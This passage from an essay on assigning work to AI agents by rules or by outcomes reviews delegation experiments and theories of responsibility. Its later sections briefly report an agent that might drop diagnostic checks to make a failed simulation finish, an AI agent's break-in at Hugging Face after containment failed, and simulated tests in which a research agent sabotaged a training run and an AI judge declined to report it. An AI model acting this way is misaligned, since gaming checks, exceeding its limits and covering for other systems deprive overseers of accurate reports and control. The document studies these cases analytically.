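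Rules can also fail because a language model doesn't follow them, which couldn't happen with the program in the die-roll studies. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites results from SOP-Bench, a test in which agents carry out written procedures from fields such as healthcare and finance. Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of the tasks correctly with one common method, and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. The best results ranged from 57% to 100% across fields. *One Step at a Time* starts from the hypothesis that success depends on how specific the instructions are, and that how they are given to the model affects how faithfully it follows them. Operators therefore can't assume that giving a language model rules will make it predictable, which is the reason rules are attractive.

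### Whether people hand over the task at all

Other experiments measure how willing people are to use an agent. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, had 73 undergraduates do 16 small jobs on a website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group could use only the ordinary menus and forms, another could also use an AI assistant, and the last was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible but could use the menus when necessary.

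| Average per task | Menus only (23 people) | Free choice (25 people) | Told to use the assistant (25 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 48.2 seconds | 51.9 seconds | 46.6 seconds |
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |

The assistant saved clicks but no measurable time. Differences between participants accounted for about half of the variation in how often people used it. Some hardly used it even when the researchers told them to.

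Dizon and colleagues expected people to keep riskier tasks for themselves, but found no clear sign of this. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages per task for deleting something and 0.25 for changing something, and the differences between types of task could be due to chance. The researchers counted messages but didn't analyse their wording, so students may have given more careful instructions for risky tasks. The count also doesn't show whether students told the assistant which steps to take or only described the result.

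In Pochampally's study, 20 students using OpenClaw rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 4.65 for sending an email to a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the others. But the students also rated the email as less successful, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks, so worse results may explain part of the lower trust in the email task.

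The students' task was to have the agent draft and send the email, but all 20 objected that it went out without a check. One wrote that a person should have reviewed it first, even though the student had prompted the agent to send it. Telling the agent to take an action apparently didn't count as final approval for it. This fits Miller's distinction between how detailed an instruction is and how much authority it gives. Like Dizon and colleagues' experiment, the study measures how people hand over tasks and doesn't compare rules with outcomes.

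*How different delegation forms can preserve control in Human Machine Teams* (2023), a Radboud University thesis, comes closer to that comparison. Participants cooked with an AI teammate in a simulated kitchen and gave it individual tasks, plays like those in Playbook, or goals. The experiment also reduced the teammate's abilities to different degrees and measured performance, trust, how much control people felt they had, and whom they held responsible. The abstract reports that the forms of delegation had different strengths and weaknesses, but doesn't rank them or give figures.

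This design improves on the die-roll studies by measuring performance and by testing the forms with an assignee that is weaker than expected. That weakness matters most when the assigner relies on the assignee's judgement. The commands for individual tasks still aren't quite the same as decision rules, because a person who gives them one after another can react to events.

### The missing experiment

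None of these experiments gives the same capable assignee the same job, specified by rules in one group and by outcome in another, and measures both the result and the side effects. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) has a design that could be adapted to do this. People write software with a language model after writing no specification, a structured one, or a more complete one. The structured version asks for the goal, the tests the result must pass, and the constraints. The design would need to change because the groups differ in how much they write down, not in whether they prescribe the method.

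A direct test could use a simulation of the web servers. Researchers would randomly assign people to write decision rules, an outcome, an outcome with limits, or an outcome with limits and reasons. The same model would carry out every set of instructions, both on ordinary days and on days with a surprise such as a slow database. Without the surprises, the test would favour rules, because the people who wrote them would have foreseen everything that happened.

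The researchers would need to count the pages visitors received, using a measure the model couldn't alter. They would also have to check for skipped backups and leaked customer data, and record how long people spent writing instructions and answering questions. They could let some participants earn a larger bonus by harming customers. The experiment would show whether the dishonesty Köbis and colleagues found with a dial also appears when people write realistic outcomes, and whether having to state limits reduces it.

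Participants would differ in how well they understood servers, so each could write instructions for the same job in two forms, one giving rules and the other describing the outcome. That would separate the effect of the form from the writer's skill. But writing the rules first might change how someone then described the outcome, so half the participants would have to describe the outcome first.

The experiment would also have to be large. With the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes about 390 independent runs per form. Detecting a rise in harmful shortcuts from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 per form, or 9,200 for all four. If each run took ten hours, the test would need 92,000 hours of running time. Researchers could compare the forms with far fewer runs by making tempting shortcuts more common than in ordinary work, but they wouldn't learn how often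 the harm would occur in normal use.

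## Who is responsible under each form

When a system causes harm in ordinary use, someone must be held responsible. Suppose the program that manages the web servers stores a copy of one customer's account page and, for the next ten minutes, shows it to everyone who tries to open their own account page. In that time, 1,000 strangers see her name and home address.

This could happen under either form of assignment. If the operator gave rules, one was to store any page that gets 100 requests a minute and show the copy to all visitors for ten minutes. If she stated only an outcome, she asked for fast pages within the daily budget, and the program came up with storing copies itself. She did not forbid it to store account pages in either case. The program's action and the harm are the same in both, so any difference in responsibility must come from the form of the assignment.

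### The responsibility gap

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Some philosophers argue that nobody may meet these conditions when an autonomous system causes harm, which leaves a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) summarises his reasoning: the programmers can't fully predict or control what the weapon will do, the commanding officer's orders don't fully determine it, and blaming the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer punishment.

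The argument is more of a problem for mandating. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes three ways a machine can be independent of people: it can act without their intervention, continuous oversight, or explicit instructions. A washing machine runs without anyone watching it, but people have decided in advance what it will do. When instructions leave a machine's behaviour partly open, people lose that control too.

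Under the storage rule, the operator had in effect decided that the program would store the account page, because the page met her condition. She wrote the rule, so she is the obvious person to hold responsible. Under the instruction that specified an outcome, she made no decision about storing pages and may not have known that the program could store them.

The difference is one of degree, though. Someone who writes a rule controls what the program does but may not foresee where the rule will apply. The operator might have tested her rule on a year of traffic in which the account page never got 100 requests a minute. Conversely, an operator who states only an outcome might know that storing pages carelessly can expose personal data. Under either form, she is still responsible for a danger she missed through carelessness, so there is a gap in responsibility only when a careful person would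 also have missed the danger.

### Responsibility for handing over the task

Porter accepts that people sometimes lack both control and foresight when a system causes harm, but denies that this excuses them. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control or awareness at that moment, but we still hold the driver responsible because they chose to drink and then drive. Porter argues that people who decide to hand a task to an autonomous system are likewise responsible for what it does, as if they had done it themselves.

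Porter calls this handover "delegation", but she means something closer to mandating, since she treats a machine that only follows fixed rules as a tool. Starting something doesn't by itself make a person responsible for everything that follows. For example, someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible if the ball knocks out a fielder. Porter thinks handing a task to a system is different because the system takes a person's place and acts with that person's authority.

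More than one person usually takes part in the handover. Porter identifies three decisions, and the table shows how they apply to her example of a self-driving car and to the web shop.

| Decision | Self-driving car | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the system the task | The owner who sets off in the car | The operator who puts the program in charge of the servers |
| Approving the system for use | The vehicle regulator | Possibly nobody outside the company |
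| Setting the system's limits and confirming that it is ready | The car's engineers | The program's developers |

If the operator gives the program the storage rule, she is responsible for the leak because she wrote the rule. The developers are much less responsible if they only supplied a program that carries out rules correctly. If she mandates the outcome instead, she is still responsible for the leak because she authorised the program to act in her place, but the developers are also responsible for how they prepared it to choose methods.

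People can have to answer for a harm without deserving blame for it. In Porter's account, they deserve blame if they were careless or ignored moral questions about the risk, such as whether those exposed to it also benefit. Even careful people deserve blame if their purpose in using the system didn't justify the risk. A car owner who sends her car out just for the novelty would be to blame for an injury, while one who chose it because it was safer might not be. By this standard, an operator who tested the program thoroughly but wanted fast pages mainly to increase sales would probably deserve some blame.

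Porter's standard seems too strict. A shop that employs a human administrator also exposes its customers to leaks for the sake of profit, and few people would blame it for a mistake that careful supervision couldn't have prevented. Porter defends her standard partly by pointing out that machines can cause accidents that wouldn't have happened if a person had done the job, but a good program also prevents some of the accidents that people cause.

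The drunk driver has also done something wrong before anyone gets hurt, whereas an operator who uses a well-tested program may not have. The comparison is therefore a better reason to make the operator explain her decision than to blame her.

### Responsibility through supervision

Nyholm questions whether these systems act on their own. He imagines a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and does most of the work, but an adult started the robbery and would step in if necessary, so we hold the adult responsible. In his view, self-driving cars and military robots also work under people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop or update them. He adds that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the damage, even though nobody could have predicted it.

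Nyholm finds it harder to say which people are responsible. In 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. A few months later, a man died when his Tesla hit a truck while in "autopilot" mode. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks responsibility depends on such things as who can take over or stop the car, who is best placed to observe it, and whose preferences its driving follows. When a company monitors and updates a car that somebody else owns, he says, the traveller sets the goal, but the company determines how the car pursues it.

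The operator chose both the goal and the method when she gave the program the storage rule. If she specifies only the outcome, she leaves the method to the program, so whoever supervises its methods takes on more of the responsibility. That could be the developers, if they monitor and update the program, or the operator, if she reviews its plans.

This works well only if somebody is supervising. If the leak starts at three in the morning, it may be over before anyone sees an alert. Nyholm discusses an argument by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin that accidents with automated cars will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect users to stay alert for them. They would have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Nyholm can reply that engineers who update a system every month are also supervising it. Such supervision is a good reason to make the engineers fix the program,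 but it doesn't give anyone control during the leak.

Nyholm concedes that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of a system altogether. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to this. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and that no person had directed each step. But DeBardeleben also points out that people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Porter's account fits this case better than Nyholm's, because OpenAI's responsibility comes from those earlier decisions, whether or not anyone supervised the agents during the attack.

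### Sharing responsibility with the system

Porter and Nyholm both assign responsibility only to people, at least for today's systems. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) proposes sharing it between people and machines. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour in future, not to lay blame. On this view, a system can have such a role without free will or consciousness. People are responsible for designing, overseeing and updating the system, and the system is responsible for carrying out its task ethically.

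Under this approach, the leak would lead to a different repair for each program. The program that followed the storage rule fulfilled its role, so the operator should correct the rule. The program that chose to store account pages failed in its role, which included choosing an acceptable method. Its developers might retrain it, or add a second system to check stored pages for personal data. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring because AI systems can act too fast for people to supervise.

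But the customer whose address leaked wants to know who will compensate her. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues leave ultimate responsibility with humans and say that legal frameworks still need work, so she still doesn't know whether to approach the operator or the developers. Giving the program a share of the responsibility could also make the people involved look less responsible than they are, especially under an outcome-only task, where the program makes more of the decisions.

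Sharing responsibility makes more sense when the assignee is human. Porter argues that people who knowingly carry out a wrongful instruction, or deliberately go beyond their instructions, share responsibility with whoever gave them the task. A human administrator who noticed that the storage rule would expose addresses and followed it anyway would be partly to blame. Porter thinks a machine could one day share responsibility in this way, but that current systems lack the necessary moral agency. When a program replaces the administrator, her share of the responsibility has to go to other people or disappear. That share would have been larger under an outcome-only task, because she would have chosen the method.

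### The test for employees and contractors

Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, have long dealt with a similar question about human workers. Traditionally, a worker is an employee if the hirer controls how they do the work, and an independent contractor if the hirer controls only the result. Modern courts also consider other facts, such as who supplies the tools. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone who hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's negligence, but can be if, for example, the hirer chose the contractor carelessly or the work was of certain especially dangerous kinds.

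This test closely resembles the distinction between delegating and mandating. Applied directly to the program, the test would make the operator liable for the leak if the program was given the storage rule, but not if it was given the outcome. In the second case, the customer would have to sue the program, which has no money and can't be a defendant.

Such a law would also reward operators for choosing the more harmful form. Suppose an operator's storage rule causes an average of 500 euros of harm a year, while the outcome-only task causes 1,000 euros of harm but saves her 300 euros in running costs, making it 200 euros worse overall. If she has to compensate customers only when she gives rules, she gains 800 euros by stating only an outcome. If she has to compensate them under both forms, she is better off keeping the rule.

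Courts often look at the operator's right to control the work instead of how much control she uses, which makes her more likely to be held responsible under this test. A hospital can employ a surgeon without telling him where to cut. Similarly, an operator who states only an outcome can usually still add rules or switch the program off, so the program resembles an employee with wide discretion. If another company runs the program as a service and decides how it works, that company resembles an independent contractor, and the customer can sue it.

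Even then, the comparison with an employee is incomplete. Porter notes that vicarious liability requires the wrongdoer to be a legal person, and a program isn't one. Making it one, Porter adds, could mean giving it legal rights. Unless the law changes, the customer needs another basis for her claim, such as the operator's own carelessness or a defect in the program. Carelessness may be easier to prove under the storage rule, because her lawyer can point to the rule. If only the outcome was specified, the lawyer has to show that the operator should have set a limit or tested for leaks.

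The form of assignment may not matter if whoever profits is liable. Porter contrasts H. L. A. Hart, who treated vicarious liability as separate from moral blame, with Tony Honoré, who justified it on the ground that people who seek a gain must bear any losses from the risks. The operator gains from fast pages under either form, so Honoré's argument would make her liable under both.

### An assignee with nothing to lose

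The rule for contractors works partly because contractors have something to lose. A builder who may have to pay for a collapsed wall has a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. DeBardeleben argues that AI systems have no such reason, and calls the mismatch "accountability asymmetry". Human operators know they could lose their job or professional standing over a bad decision, and this affects what they do. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down an AI system after a failure, but the system had no career at stake when it acted, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it.

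In DeBardeleben's main example, an AI agent has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, either of which might hide evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their reputation. The agent might predict the damage just as well and still do it if its developers had strongly rewarded it for finishing jobs.

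The inability to deter a system with punishment matters more for mandating, because deterrence works by influencing choices. A program following the storage rule makes no choices, and the threat of losing her job can deter the operator who wrote the rule. When she specifies only an outcome, the system chooses the method, and that threat does not affect its choice.

DeBardeleben points out that holding a company liable affects a system's actions only through what the company does beforehand, such as limiting the system's permissions or requiring approval for risky changes. Without such measures, liability determines who pays after the harm but doesn't prevent it. He therefore only partly agrees with the reply that nobody expects an aircraft's autopilot to fear punishment either, and that holding companies liable is enough.

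DeBardeleben thinks giving AI systems something to lose could backfire, because they might hide their own defects to keep their authority. He would rather have a separate process review the system's proposals, but a second AI system isn't necessarily independent. He describes simulated tests by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

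DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how much fear of consequences improves human work. If training made a system avoid harmful shortcuts as reliably as the threat of dismissal makes people avoid them, its lack of fear would matter much less. He identifies a missing safeguard but doesn't establish that AI systems behave worse than people.

### Do people punish the assigner less?

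Deterring the assigner works only if other people hold her responsible for what the assignee does. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether people are more lenient toward the assigner when the assignee is a machine. In the laboratory experiment, 149 people at a German university each had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles, then chose whether to use their own answers or hand the task over. One group could hand it to another participant, and the other group to an algorithm with the same error rate as the participants.

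The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money if that answer was correct. That person could also raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros). They set an amount in advance for each combination of choice and result. The table gives the average change in pay.

| Group and result | Used own answers | Handed the task over | p-value for the difference |
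|---|---|---|---|
| Human assignee, success | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.720 |
| Machine assignee, success | +23.78 | +27.00 | 0.106 |
| Human assignee, failure | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.559 |
| Machine assignee, failure | +8.53 | +12.96 | 0.041 |

After a failure, people who had handed the task to a machine received on average 4.43 units more than people who had failed by themselves. The difference was only 0.97 units for people who had handed the task to another person, and it could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people avoid punishment. Punishment here means a smaller reward, since all the averages were positive.

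The evidence is weaker than it first appears, because Feier and colleagues tested the two groups separately. The gap between 4.43 and 0.97 is about 3.5 units, with a standard error of about 2.7 estimated from their p-values, so chance could explain it. People who used a machine also received 3.22 units more after a success, so the evaluators may simply have liked the decision to use one, whatever the result.

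Participants didn't seem to expect lenient treatment for using a machine. Of those who could hand the task to a machine, 56% did, compared with 46% of those who could hand it to another person, and this difference could be due to chance. People were more likely to hand over the task if they thought they had made many mistakes.

The experiment also can't show whether stating an outcome protects an assigner from punishment better than giving rules, because participants wrote no instructions and only chose whose answers would count. An experiment comparing the two forms would have to let the third person see the assigner's instructions to the machine before setting the reward.
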